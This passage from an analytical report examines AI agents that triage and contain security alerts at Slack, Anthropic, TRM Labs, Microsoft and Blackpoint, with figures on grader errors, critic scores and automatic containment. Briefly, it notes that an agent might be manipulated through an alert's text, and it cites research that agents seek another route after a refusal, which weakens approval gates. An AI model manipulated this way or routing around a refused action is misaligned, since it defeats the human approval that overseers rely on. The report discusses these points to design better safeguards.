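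The main weakness is that the graders can also be wrong. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) examined this kind of testing at Amazon. Simulated customers brought retail and airline requests to 25 versions of agents, and a largely automatic check of the resulting records showed whether each agent had done the task. Of the conversations that the main grader accepted, 20% had failed. The grader was still useful, because 40% of all conversations had failed.

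The grader was good at telling strong agents from weak ones, but when two versions had similar success rates, it preferred the worse one 31% of the time. This matters to a team like Security Center's because a new prompt often makes only a small difference. Averaging the scores of four graders left the error rate at 31%, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Graders may also favour agents built by their own developer. Compared with an OpenAI model, an Anthropic grader favoured Anthropic's agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale.

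Shared mistakes are a particular risk for Security Center because, as Taylor acknowledges, the public models behind the agent don't inherently know how to fix Salesforce-specific security problems. If the graders are similar models and lack the same knowledge, they could approve a plausible but wrong recommendation. Kim and colleagues found that when models graded other models' answers, they marked wrong answers as correct if they would have made the same mistakes themselves.

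Simulated customers are also an imperfect substitute. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model playing the customer, and the customer service agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points. The simulated customers were more polite than real people, asked more questions and exposed different failures. Taylor notes that Security Center's real customers often use ambiguous language and unexpected terms, which a simulation may not reproduce. The team could rely less on both kinds of model by planting a known attack in test data and using ordinary code to check whether the agent names the right account.

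### A 20% cut in containment time

Levi's next target for SATA is to cut the time it takes to contain an incident by 20%. Faster triage may not be enough. If containment takes five hours and triage takes 20 minutes of that, instant triage would save less than 7%. The team therefore plans to have agents work out how far an attack has spread, reconstruct its timeline and automate some of the response. Levi says these steps need strong safeguards so that they don't disrupt users or systems. The target has no published baseline or deadline, and Levi doesn't say whether containment time is measured from the intrusion, the alert or the analyst's first look.

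## Investigating an alert with several agents: Slack and Anthropic

Slack, the workplace messaging company owned by Salesforce, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have both described agents that investigate complex alerts for their own security teams. A complex investigation at Slack can take hundreds of requests to language models and produce megabytes of text. Slack uses an ordinary program to control the order in which its agents work and to have a separate agent review their findings. Anthropic gives its agents tools, data and a goal, and lets the model decide how to investigate.

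### Why one prompt gave uneven results

Slack's engineers take turns on call to review the alerts from a system that handles billions of events a day. *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* (Slack, December 2025) describes their first attempt to automate this review, in late May 2025. It was little more than a 300-word prompt run in an existing coding agent. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a security analyst, listed the data it could search and the steps to follow, and specified the report format and the possible verdicts.

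In some runs, the model compared evidence from several sources and produced excellent results. In others, it jumped to a convenient or unfounded conclusion. With the payroll clerk's login, for example, one run might check the travel calendar and find the forwarding rule, while another might stop after seeing that the password was correct. The engineers added instructions to question assumptions, verify facts in more than one source and use all the available data. This helped somewhat, but the model could still ignore the instructions, and the engineers concluded that a prompt could not give them enough control.

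Slack therefore moved the control into a program that makes separate calls to models, each with one task and a required output format. The prompt instruction "Question your evidence" became a separate task that the program always runs. The format constrains only the form of an answer, so a model can still fill the fields with invented content. Slack also found that a call can fail if the format is too complicated for the model.

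*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) suggests why this might help. It compared single agents with coordinated groups on data tasks, across 35 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Coordination helped most where the single agent did worst. The four largest gains, of 37 to 47 percentage points, were all with GPT-5.5. On three of those benchmarks, the single agent had answered at least 89% of the tasks without looking anything up. Forcing it to look something up, or to make as many calls as the group, closed no more than 37% of the gap, so more searching explains only part of the benefit.

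### The Director, the Experts and the Critic

Slack's system has three kinds of agent. The Director runs the investigation by asking questions. Four Experts answer them, each from its own data sources:

- Access covers logins, permissions and the services at the edge of the network.
- Cloud covers servers and networks.
- Code covers source code and system settings.
- Threat covers information about known attackers.

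The Critic checks the Experts' findings against the evidence they cite and scores each one. The engineers drew partly on tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident.

An investigation has three phases. In the discovery phase, the Director puts the same question to all four Experts, so that every data source gets examined. After each round it decides whether to continue or move on. Once it is clear which Experts have relevant evidence, the trace phase begins, and the Director questions one Expert at a time. In the conclude phase, it writes the final report. The number of rounds has no preset limit.

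For the clerk's login, the Director might first ask all the Experts what the account did in the following hour. If the Access Expert reported the forwarding rule, the Director could then ask that Expert whether anyone else had signed in from the same address. The program sets the phases and the review, but the Director chooses the questions and the Experts choose their searches, which a playbook would set in advance.

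Slack uses its cheapest models for the Experts, because they read raw logs and so process the most text. A mid-priced model acts as the Critic and opens only the evidence behind submitted findings. The most expensive model acts as the Director and reads a short summary of the credible findings.

This puts the weakest models closest to the evidence, but that may matter less than it seems. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on computer logs from 51 scenarios, some attacks and some harmless. Smaller models matched or outperformed larger ones on several tasks. However, the models often mistook harmless activity for attacks, which is a reason to check what the Experts report.

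### A journal, a review and a timeline

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the program has to send everything the model needs with each call. Agent software usually does this by resending a growing history of messages and search results. In a long investigation, this history becomes slow and expensive to process, the model's answers get worse, and the history eventually exceeds the context window, the most text the model can read at once.

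Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* (April 2026) explains how three documents replace the message history. The Director's journal records its decisions, observations, confirmed facts, open questions, actions and working theories. Every agent receives the journal in its prompt.

The Critic's review lists each of the Experts' findings with a score and comments. The Critic starts from a summary and uses tools to look up the exact search an Expert ran, the result, and the other tools the Expert could have used. This lets it notice when an Expert misread a result or searched in the wrong place.

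In a separate task, the Critic combines the latest review, the previous timeline and the journal into a new timeline that gives its most plausible account of what happened. The Critic leaves out events without credible evidence, merges duplicates and prefers the better-supported source when times conflict. It also lists up to three important gaps for the Director to consider.

Slack argues that this would be worthwhile even if context windows were unlimited, because a long history could stop agents from responding properly to new information. *OrchBench* (2026) offers only partial support. In its simulations, several agents scored an average of 0.302 higher than one agent on quality when the context limit was 16,000 tokens, but only 0.007 higher when it was 128,000. At the higher limit, several agents still did much better on problems with 100 parts, but worse on those with 50 or fewer. Slack's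 longest investigations probably resemble the 100-part problems, but a simple alert may not need several agents.

Agents can also lose evidence when they write up their results. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on investigating reconstructed attacks hidden among ordinary activity. On average, the agents retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attackers' actions that the logs could prove, but their reports cited enough evidence for only 25.0%. Slack's system, which the study did not test, has to condense its evidence in a similar way after every round.

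### A kernel-module alert from start to finish

Slack published edited extracts from an investigation of an alert about a kernel module, which is code that runs inside the core of an operating system. Attackers sometimes load kernel modules to hide their activity. A detection rule had raised the alert on a developer's computer at 09:31:26.

The Director made its first journal entry 55 seconds later. It noted that the user was running as root, with full administrative rights, and that the command was a script from a software package. The command was not modprobe, the usual program for loading kernel modules. The Director listed questions about the user's role, the type of computer and the available logs, and identified four areas of expertise it needed.

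By 09:34:06 it had a likely explanation. The rule had matched "kmod" in the script's file path, although the script had not loaded a module. About a minute later, the Director recorded that developers have root access on these computers by design and tentatively judged the alert a false positive.

It then listed what still needed checking: which process had started the script, whether modprobe or a similar program had loaded a module, and what else had happened during the session. The Cloud Expert's search returned 6,046 events, which showed that a package installation had set off a series of maintenance scripts. Modprobe had run after all, but only with options that list a module's dependencies without loading any modules.

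The Critic scored the published findings between 0.85 and 0.92, and the timeline 0.83. At 09:40:47 the Director noted that all four Experts agreed the alert was a false positive, and moved to the conclude phase. The Director's last entry, just under ten minutes after the alert, recommended changing the rule to distinguish such scripts from real module loading. Slack confirms that the verdict was correct.

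The agreement between the four Experts is weaker evidence than it appears. According to the timeline's list of gaps, a "secondary analyst" did not find the process that started the script because it used the wrong field name, and missed the modprobe commands because it searched the wrong path. If this analyst was one of the four, it reached the same verdict without the main evidence. The preliminary assessment was also in the journal, so any Expert that started later could read the expected answer first. Slack warns that sharing too much information between agents encourages confirmation bias.

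The agents also never found the login that started the session or the command that began the installation. The user's role, the working hours and the expected package names pointed to routine maintenance, but an intruder using the developer's account could have left a similar record. Of the missing events, the login and the command were the most likely to reveal an intruder.

### The credential an Expert missed

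In another investigation, the alert was for a sequence of commands that can be a sign of a break-in. The agents traced the commands to a legitimate monitoring job. They also looked at the chain of processes that had led to the commands, and one of these processes had a credential, such as a password or access key, in its command line. This is unsafe because command lines are often copied into logs, where other people may be able to read them.

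An Expert had judged that credentials were handled securely, but the Critic noticed the exposed credential while reviewing the Expert's work. The Director then focused the investigation on it. The final report recommended escalation and pointed out the Expert's mistake. Slack's engineers passed the problem to the team responsible for the service.

A playbook for the original alert would probably have confirmed the monitoring job and closed the case. The example also shows that a second agent can find a mistake in evidence the first has retrieved. But Slack chose the case to illustrate what the system can do, so it doesn't show how often the Critic catches such mistakes.

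### Is one model's review of another evidence?

Slack has published the Critic's scores for 170,000 findings:

| Score | Label | Criterion | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | Trustworthy | Several sources, no contradictions | 37.7% |
| 0.7–0.89 | Highly plausible | One corroborating source | 25.4% |
| 0.5–0.69 | Plausible | Mixed evidence | 11.1% |
| 0.3–0.49 | Speculative | Poor evidence | 10.4% |
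| 0.0–0.29 | Misguided | No evidence, or misinterpreted evidence | 15.4% |

The Critic placed 25.8% of the findings, or about 44,000, below the threshold for plausible. If it was even roughly right, the Experts' findings need to be checked before anyone relies on them. But these percentages reflect one model's judgment of other models' work and are not error rates. Slack doesn't report comparing the Critic's judgments with those of human analysts. An investigation also produces many findings, so we can't tell from these figures how many alerts received the wrong verdict.

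The Critic may not apply its criteria consistently either. In the kernel-module case, it gave 0.92 to the finding that a package installation had caused the activity. A score that high requires several sources, but the published comment on the finding mentions only one search.

The Critic's approval is evidence that a finding is true only if the Critic approves true findings more often than false ones. Suppose the Experts produce 1,000 findings, 800 of them true, and the Critic approves 720 of the true ones. If it also approves 60 of the 200 false ones, 92% of the approved findings are true (720 of 780), compared with 80% before the review. If it instead approves 160 of the false ones, only 82% are true (720 of 880), so the review has added very little. Slack could estimate both approval rates by having analysts check a random sample of approved and rejected findings.

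Agreement between models can be weak evidence that a claim is true, because models share errors. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but had almost no effect on how often both accepted a false claim. Slack's Critic has an advantage over these models because it can look at the logs behind a claim.

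In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) studied a task closer to the Critic's, planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two new reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than this mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. A cheaper model from a different company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

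Slack acknowledges that the review might give "a false sense of assurance", since a model also produces it, and offers three answers. The first is that the Critic uses a stronger model than the Experts. Song's result for the cheaper reviewer supports this choice, though Anand and colleagues found that a larger model isn't always better at reading logs. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer share more errors, and Slack doesn't say whose models it uses.

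The second answer is that the Critic may judge only the findings the Experts submit, which gives it fewer opportunities to invent things. It also works in a separate call, which avoids the same-context self-review that Tsegai and colleagues found harmful. But its tools only let it inspect searches the Experts have already made, so it can point out that a search was inadequate but can't run a better one.

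Slack relies on the timeline to remove findings that don't fit the rest of the evidence. It argues that an invented finding can survive only if it fits better than any competing real observation. This works if the agents have retrieved a competing observation, but they may not have one if nobody has searched the relevant log. Removing findings that don't fit may also help an intruder who imitates routine maintenance, because the one event that reveals the intrusion is likely to be removed.

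### How CLUE works at Anthropic

Anthropic's security team built its system, CLUE (Claude Looks Up Evidence), with the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic (2026) describes CLUE in an article promoting Claude Code. Jackie Bow, the team's technical lead, says they had a proof of concept in a day and a working implementation within a week.

CLUE has two functions. The triage function examines each alert before an analyst sees it. It gathers context from staff chat messages, internal documents, code and company data, then assigns a verdict and a confidence score. For instance, if an alert reports an unexpected change to a server, CLUE might find messages in which engineers planned it for that afternoon. Bow considers this internal context the main thing alerts lack.

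CLUE's investigation function lets analysts ask questions in ordinary language. A coordinating agent sends out other agents to search in parallel, then combines what they find. In one demonstration, the team asked whether three contractors had opened any documents they shouldn't have in the past two months, and CLUE finished in minutes. Bow estimates that this would normally take at least half a day, because someone would have to compare access logs, permissions and document classifications. A typical investigation takes three or four minutes and uses about 25 tool calls and 11 database queries.

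The team debated how tightly to control Claude's investigations. Their experience with SOAR software suggested writing playbooks that define every step. But when they gave Claude only tools and a goal, it often investigated in ways they would not have prescribed, and sometimes found context they would have missed. They decided to limit which tools and data Claude can use and let it choose how to investigate.

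### False positives, hours and accuracy

Anthropic says that about one in three alerts was a false positive before CLUE triage and that the rate has since dropped to 7%. It doesn't say what period either rate covers or who decided which alerts were false. CLUE also has a separate verdict for "expected behavior", so some alerts on harmless activity may not count as false positives, and the other 93% weren't necessarily attacks.

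A lower false positive rate means higher precision, but it doesn't measure recall. If 200 of 300 alerts deserve an analyst's attention, CLUE has a 7% false positive rate whether it passes on all 200 plus 15 false positives, or only 93 plus 7 false positives.

Anthropic also reports that in 30 days CLUE made roughly 27,000 tool calls and 12,000 queries, which would have taken people an estimated 1,870 hours. That is about four minutes per tool call (1,870 × 60 ÷ 27,000), assuming the calls include the queries. A person could believably take four minutes to open another program, write a search and read the result.

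The total is less convincing as a measure of time saved. At 25 calls each, 27,000 calls would be about 1,080 investigations, each replacing about an hour and three-quarters of work. But Anthropic also says that CLUE makes far more calls than an analyst reasonably could. An analyst might have settled many of the same cases with five or six searches. As with Databricks's 6,500 hours, the figure mostly counts work that nobody would have done. Inefficiency also raises it, since ten pointless searches by an agent add about 40 minutes to the total.

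Anthropic acknowledges that the main gap in its figures is accuracy, which is harder to measure than speed. Its team reviews CLUE's verdicts, records disagreements and keeps a transcript of every investigation. It is still working out how to measure how often CLUE catches something analysts would have missed, and how often CLUE misses something they would have caught.

### The case for fixed steps

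Fixed steps guarantee that certain work gets done. In Slack's discovery phase, every Expert receives the question, and the Critic reviews the findings even if they seem to agree. An agent that chooses its own steps may skip a source because it already has a plausible answer, as Slack's first prototype sometimes did. Fixed steps also make failures easier to locate, because engineers can test each task separately. Databricks likewise preferred narrow instructions for its triage agents.

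Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from real alerts. They compared SherAgent, their guided system, with an internet company's existing tool, which used a language model without structured guidance. The task was to find how each attack began. SherAgent gives the model search templates, a record of the leads it has followed and criteria for deciding when it has finished, but the model still chooses which leads to pursue.

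Over three runs on 175 alerts, SherAgent succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the existing tool. It gave the same result in all three runs for 88.5% of cases, compared with 66.5% for the existing tool. Guidance helped most when log entries were missing, but even with complete logs SherAgent succeeded about 99% of the time and the existing tool 77%. The advantage held across four models, and SherAgent's success rate with its weakest model was 85.1%, well above the existing tool's best.

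Some features of the comparison favour SherAgent. Li and colleagues built it after studying how the existing tool failed, and they deliberately chose many alerts with missing logs. The existing tool was also fairly basic and its searches were poorly focused, so its results may not apply to a well-designed open agent such as CLUE. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* also found that the same models gave more accurate verdicts with a structured workflow than without one, but it used only one invented alert and logs from two half-hour periods.

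### The case for open exploration

The main argument for letting agents choose their own steps is that a new kind of attack may leave traces in places a fixed procedure doesn't cover. Anthropic connects this with the "bitter lesson", an idea from AI research that systems built around human ways of reasoning tend to do worse than general methods that find their own approach. If this holds for security work, detailed steps will become more of a hindrance as models improve.

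Anthropic's evidence for its design is that CLUE has found useful things by unexpected routes. But Slack reports the same of its more structured system, whose agents have discovered weak access policies and problematic code without being asked. These discoveries can't show which design is better without counts of how often each one makes them and how often it misses the attack it was supposed to find.

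Research on whether better models need less structure is mixed, and the main studies are not about security. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a pair in which one agent planned and the other carried out the plan. The pair did modestly better with a weaker model, but this advantage almost disappeared with Claude Opus 4.6, and the single agent cost less.

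*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested three agent designs with five models on questions for general-purpose assistants. Changing the design changed one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structure on the harder questions, although the researchers had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the design. Models from Google and OpenAI did not benefit from several agents in the same way, so a design that suits one company's models may not suit another's.

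Anthropic also treats variation between runs as an advantage, because a second investigation of the same alert may find something the first missed. This helps only if the team runs the agent more than once. Suppose an agent catches 70% of attacks on any one run. With a single run, whether it catches a particular attack is partly luck. If misses are independent, running it twice and escalating whenever either run finds something reduces the share of missed attacks from 30% to 9%. But the cost doubles, and an agent that wrongly escalates 5% of harmless alerts would now escalate almost 10%. Anthropic is experimenting with running several strategies in parallel and comparing the results.

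### A test that could decide between them

A fair test would give both designs the same model, tools, data and spending limit, and run each several times on the same alerts. Testers would need to know which alerts came from attacks. They couldn't rely on the agents' own reports, because the existing tool in Li and colleagues' study reported far more successes than the 64.7% that people could verify. They would count missed attacks separately from needless escalations.

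The alerts should include attacks that the people who wrote the fixed steps have never seen, because an open route ought to have its greatest advantage there. The test also needs a third design, in which an open agent's findings go to a separate critic. Slack's system combines fixed phases with independent review, so without this third design nobody could tell which of the two caused a better result.

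Tests should also vary the available logs. Wang and colleagues presented the same attacks with up to seven different sets of logs. When they removed all logs except those from individual computers, the share of provable attack actions that agents supported with evidence fell by only 1.6 percentage points. Yet the agents no longer supported 35.5% of the actions they had supported before, even though the remaining logs could still prove them. Newly supported actions offset most of this loss in the average, so a test that reported only averages would have missed the change.

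Finally, the testers would have to repeat the comparison with each new generation of models. If Anthropic is right, the advantage of fixed steps should shrink and eventually reverse, starting with unfamiliar attacks. If the advantage persists, the extra engineering is worth keeping even as models improve.

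## Letting agents close alerts and change systems: TRM Labs and automatic containment

The agents at Slack and Anthropic investigate an alert and report what they found. TRM Labs, which analyses blockchain data to help fight crime, has an agent that also closes some alerts and approves some changes to the company's infrastructure without asking anyone. *Scaling Security in the Age of AI, Part 2* (Jessurun and Franklin, 2026) describes how the agent works and which decisions the company leaves to people.

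At first, the agent only updated software packages with known vulnerabilities. It opened pull requests, which are proposed code changes that people can review before merging them. The team then noticed that the rest of its security work followed the same steps with different tools. Somebody received an alert, investigated it, diagnosed the problem, fixed it and closed the alert. TRM therefore built a single orchestrator, in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus chooses tool calls in a loop, and gave it tools for every kind of work.

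### One orchestrator with 56 tools

Requests reach the orchestrator through Slack and start one of four workflows. An automated message in the security alerts channel starts triage. A link to an infrastructure pull request starts a code review. A question in the IT help channel gets an answer in the same thread. If an engineer asks for fixes to vulnerable packages, the orchestrator passes the job to a separate coding agent in an isolated environment, and ten of these agents can work at once.

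Suppose an alert at 2 a.m. warns that a storage folder is open to the public. Previously, the engineer on call would look up the folder's owner, check whether colleagues had closed the same alert before, write a paragraph in Slack and close the ticket by hand. Now the agent looks up this information first. It then closes the alert if the alert fits a well-understood, low-risk pattern, flags it if a person needs to judge it, or escalates it with the context gathered. Jessurun and Franklin don't list the patterns that allow the agent to close an alert.

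The orchestrator has 56 tools, but the model is given only those that suit the channel and the task. For alerts it gets about 25, which let it read from cloud, network and code systems, search internal documents and close an alert. Jessurun and Franklin report that offering fewer tools improved the model's decisions more than rewriting prompts did, though they give no measurements. Restricting the tools also limits the harm the agent can do. A model triaging an alert can read code but can't approve changes to it, so an attacker who manipulated it through the alert's text couldn't use it to approve bad code.

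### What needs a person

| Work | What the agent does alone | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Closes well-understood, low-risk alerts | Decides the rest |
| Code review | Approves a few kinds of low-risk infrastructure change | Reviews other changes, and merges all of them |
| Patches | Writes the fix and opens a pull request | Merges it |
| Staff help | Answers questions | Handles the remaining tickets |
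| Irreversible actions | Analyses the risk | Clicks Proceed or Cancel |

The agent is allowed to approve changes such as corrections to a file's layout, new read-only permissions outside the live systems, and one-line additions to the list of outside addresses that TRM's servers may contact. Letting it approve new addresses is questionable, because a one-line addition is easy to read but could be what somebody needs to steal data. The risk depends on which address is added, and Jessurun and Franklin don't explain how the agent checks this.

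The agent approves changes through an ordinary user account, so its approval satisfies the rule that a designated reviewer must accept certain changes. A person still has to merge each change, but if that person can be the engineer who wrote it, no other person has to read it first.

### Why the button sits outside the model

Before an irreversible action, the agent posts a risk report in Slack with two buttons, Proceed and Cancel, and waits. Slack's button system, not the model, handles the confirmation.

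With an approval button, the action can't start until somebody clicks. If approval instead depended on the model's interpretation of a chat reply, the model could treat "go ahead once Priya has checked the backup" as an unconditional yes. It could also mistake a sentence in the alert for an approval, or apply yesterday's permission to today's action. TRM similarly uses ordinary code to stop its patching agent from running certain destructive commands, such as one that deletes a database table, even if the model generates them.

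The person who clicks the button relies on a risk report written by the model, so if the report leaves out that a server also runs the payroll, that person may not know. Cancelling one action may also not be enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let agents do, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. An approval gate therefore has to cover every tool that could produce the same result.

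### One month at TRM

In 30 days the orchestrator handled about 10,000 interactions. It closed 238 alerts, or 17% of those it received, which implies that it received about 1,400, or 47 a day. Triage cost $0.29 per alert, or about $400 for the month and $1.70 for every alert closed. This is very little compared with the cost of an engineer's time, but it excludes the engineers who maintain the system and the more than 1,100 tests that every change must pass.

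The agent settled 45% of requests for staff help without creating a ticket, though some of the people asking may have given up, which would also leave no ticket. For the other requests, it included the whole conversation in the ticket so the person taking over didn't have to start again.

Jessurun and Franklin give no error rate for the closed alerts. If 1% were wrong, that would be two or three a month. Several of the agent's tools check for insecure settings and exposed data, so a mistake might leave a weakness unfixed rather than let an intruder go undetected. TRM writes a new test after every failure in production and reports that no type of failure has recurred, but it can write tests only for failures that somebody notices. A wrongly closed alert could easily go unnoticed unless the team reviews a sample of closed alerts.

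TRM's agent closes a much smaller share of alerts than Databricks's agents, which set aside about 97%. TRM's agent may be more cautious, but it also reads everything in the channel, while Databricks's agents read only low-severity alerts.

### Containment without approval

Some commercial systems disable accounts and disconnect computers without asking a person for approval, because an intruder could do a lot of damage before anyone read the request.

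Blackpoint Cyber runs a security operations center for firms that manage other companies' computers. In July 2026 it released an agent that protects Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. According to the company's *The Clock Is Ticking*, a machine learning filter first separates likely threats from noise. If the agent's confidence is high enough for a known attack pattern, such as a suspicious login or mail rule, it suspends the account, forces a password reset, disrupts open sessions and records its reasoning. Cases below the threshold go to a human analyst. Containment takes less than two minutes on average and can take as little as 21 seconds.

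The payroll clerk's case shows the risk of acting so quickly. The forwarding rule appeared eight minutes after the strange login. An agent that acted on the login alone would stop the intruder before the rule existed, but it would also suspend clerks who logged in while on holiday. Waiting for the rule would give the agent much better evidence, but the intruder would already have had eight minutes in the mailbox.

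Blackpoint doesn't publish the confidence threshold or a false positive rate, or explain how a wrongly suspended user regains access. Before release, the company ran the agent alongside its analysts until the recommendations "consistently matched" theirs, which is even vaguer than Salesforce's 95%. It also describes the training data inconsistently, citing millions of accounts and thousands of breaches in the article but nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches in a press release issued the same day (Blackpoint Cyber, 2026).

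Microsoft Defender, a suite of security software, has a feature called automatic attack disruption. It combines signals from computers, accounts, email and online services, and acts when they indicate an attack with high confidence. Microsoft says it can disable an account or block all communication with a suspicious device, among other actions.

In 2026 Microsoft added device isolation to its attack disruption feature, which can now cut a computer off from the network. Microsoft says the feature does this only at a confidence threshold kept at 99% precision, so about one isolation in a hundred should be a mistake. Microsoft describes the analysis as AI-driven correlation, not as a language model choosing its own steps, so attack disruption may not strictly be an AI agent, but it can change systems without human approval.

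Microsoft's example is an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. Defender selected isolation as the response at 09:25:02 and had isolated the computer by 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the alerts. But the employee had opened the file sometime between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may have had up to 53 minutes before the alerts.

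An isolated computer keeps its connection to Microsoft's security services, so analysts can still examine it. The isolation ends automatically after a set time, or earlier if an operator releases the computer. Operators can re-enable a disabled account from the incident page, though Microsoft warns that releasing a computer or account too early could let the attacker resume. Other software can undo containment by accident, such as a script that regularly re-enables the accounts of all current employees.

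Customers can exempt particular users, devices and network addresses, but the automation settings are easy to misread. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists "semi" automation levels at which some or all remediation requires approval. But Microsoft explains in its setup instructions that attack disruption still acts without manual approval at the semi level. An administrator who chose that level to require approval would therefore not be able to approve containment before it happened.

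### Legitimate users locked out

On Saturday 19 April 2025, administrators at many organisations found that Microsoft's account service, Entra ID, had locked out legitimate users. Microsoft had just introduced a feature that checks for leaked passwords and marks the affected users as high risk. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that administrators suspected false alarms because the blocked accounts had passwords used nowhere else. Microsoft blamed an internal error in how it had logged tokens, the digital passes that keep users signed in, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes an administrator who was locked out and traced the feature's arrival in the organisation's system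 to 05:00 that morning.

One fault locked many accounts at once, including some belonging to people who would normally fix the problem. No AI agent planned these lockouts, but they show how automatic systems can make many mistakes at the same time.

Automatic containment can disrupt a company even when it is correct, if the security analysts don't know it has happened. In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, Enriquez (2026) studied an incident from spring 2025, which CSO Online recounts in *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). An employee entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes, Microsoft Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't know Defender had done this and thought the attack was spreading, so they started an emergency escalation that involved the company's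 security leaders. In a test, Enriquez also found that an attacker could deliberately cause Defender to disable every account on a small network.

### How sure a system should be before it acts

A simple rule gives the confidence that automatic containment needs. Let p be the probability that the activity is an attack, A the loss that acting now would avoid if it is, and D the cost of acting if it is not. Waiting costs pA on average, and acting costs (1 − p)D. Acting is therefore better when pA > (1 − p)D, which rearranges to:

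p > D/(A + D)

With A at $200,000, the threshold depends heavily on what the action would disrupt. The costs here are invented for illustration:

| Action | Cost if wrong (D) | Act if the probability of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one employee's account | $10,000 | 5% |
| Isolate a shared server | $200,000 | 50% |
| Shut down a whole network | $2 million | 91% |

A is the extra loss from waiting, not all the damage an attack could do. If an analyst could respond within five minutes and an intruder could do only $20,000 of damage in that time, the threshold for suspending the account would rise from 5% to 33%. The case for automatic action is therefore much stronger at 3 a.m. in a company with no night shift than in a SOC where an analyst is already looking at the alert.

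Faster attacks increase A, because the intruder gets more done while the defenders wait. According to the SANS Institute, AI attackers gain privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as human benchmarks. At that rate, an hour of a human attacker's work takes about 77 seconds, which is less time than Defender took to isolate the computer at QNET. The institute also describes an attack in which an AI agent issued about 20,000 commands. It took four days to go from first reconnaissance to a full attack, so people could have had time to respond if they had noticed it early.

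Salesforce's *Spy vs. Spy at Machine Speed* also argues for fast, autonomous defence, but warns against an agent that shuts down a hospital's entire data network because an attacker has compromised one noncritical application. The agent in this example is right that there is an attack but chooses the wrong response, so greater confidence that the attack is real would not prevent the mistake. Shutting down the network would do far more harm than the attack, so A is negative once that harm is subtracted. Isolating the one application might stop the attack with little disruption. An agent therefore has to apply the rule to each possible action separately, and it needs to know what else depends on the system it is about to disconnect.

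Kelly McCracken, Salesforce's deputy chief information security officer, would have a person trigger any action that causes an outage. That is sensible for a hospital network but probably too strict for a single laptop. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365* reported that Microsoft at first excluded important systems from automatic containment. Microsoft later added forms of containment meant to keep critical systems running.

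Microsoft's 99% precision would exceed even the 91% threshold, but the figure is an average for isolating workstations, and Microsoft doesn't explain how it was measured. An average can also include individual cases with much weaker evidence. Accuracy can fall over time, too. A fall to 90.8%, like the one Khanna and colleagues found, would hardly affect the decision to suspend one account but would put a $2 million shutdown just below its threshold.

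Automatic containment depends on confirming that an attack is real, and practitioners seem wary of relying on AI for that judgment. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) describes the 2026 SANS AI Survey of 536 professionals, 63% of whom reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. Respondents were far less comfortable letting AI confirm that an attack was real than letting it classify threats.

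### Actions that can be undone

Being able to reverse an action lowers D. If the help desk can restore the clerk's account in ten minutes, a wrongful suspension does little harm unless it happens just before the payroll deadline. Doug Miller, who runs integrated threat management at Salesforce, wants every action an agent takes to be "reversible and recoverable".

Even a reversible action can be undone only if someone notices the mistake, knows which system caused it and still has the access to reverse it. In the spring 2025 incident, the analysts didn't know which system was responsible, and the Entra lockouts left some administrators without the access they needed. An organisation can prepare by keeping an emergency administrator account that is exempt from automatic containment. Microsoft generally advises against such exemptions because they leave an opening for attackers, so the account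 needs close monitoring.

Closing an alert is reversible, since an analyst can easily reopen it, but somebody has to notice the mistake first. TRM's rule that people must approve irreversible actions therefore doesn't protect it against wrongly closed alerts.

### Whether hurried approval is real oversight

An approval gate helps only if the approver can recognise a bad action and has time to stop it. In November 2026, outages hit several large US banks and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked them to badly implemented patches for vulnerabilities that AI had found. Amit Shah, head of the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving such a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Cliff Steinhauer of the National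 Cybersecurity Alliance said teams don't always have time to test every update fully, but considered this a necessary phase, like closing a bridge to repair a crack.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a randomised trial at Microsoft in which 167 security analysts each judged 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw an agent's verdicts and explanations, including errors that Bono had planted to measure how well they corrected the agent. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, 46% of these analysts missed it, compared with 17% of those working without the agent. Asking a person to confirm that an alert is safe to close may therefore add little protection.

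The analysts were more independent when the agent called an email malicious. They still wrongly accepted 54% of its planted false alarms, but analysts without the agent misjudged 48% of the same kind of email, and the difference was not statistically significant. Bono concludes that the analysts who had the agent did not rubber-stamp these verdicts.

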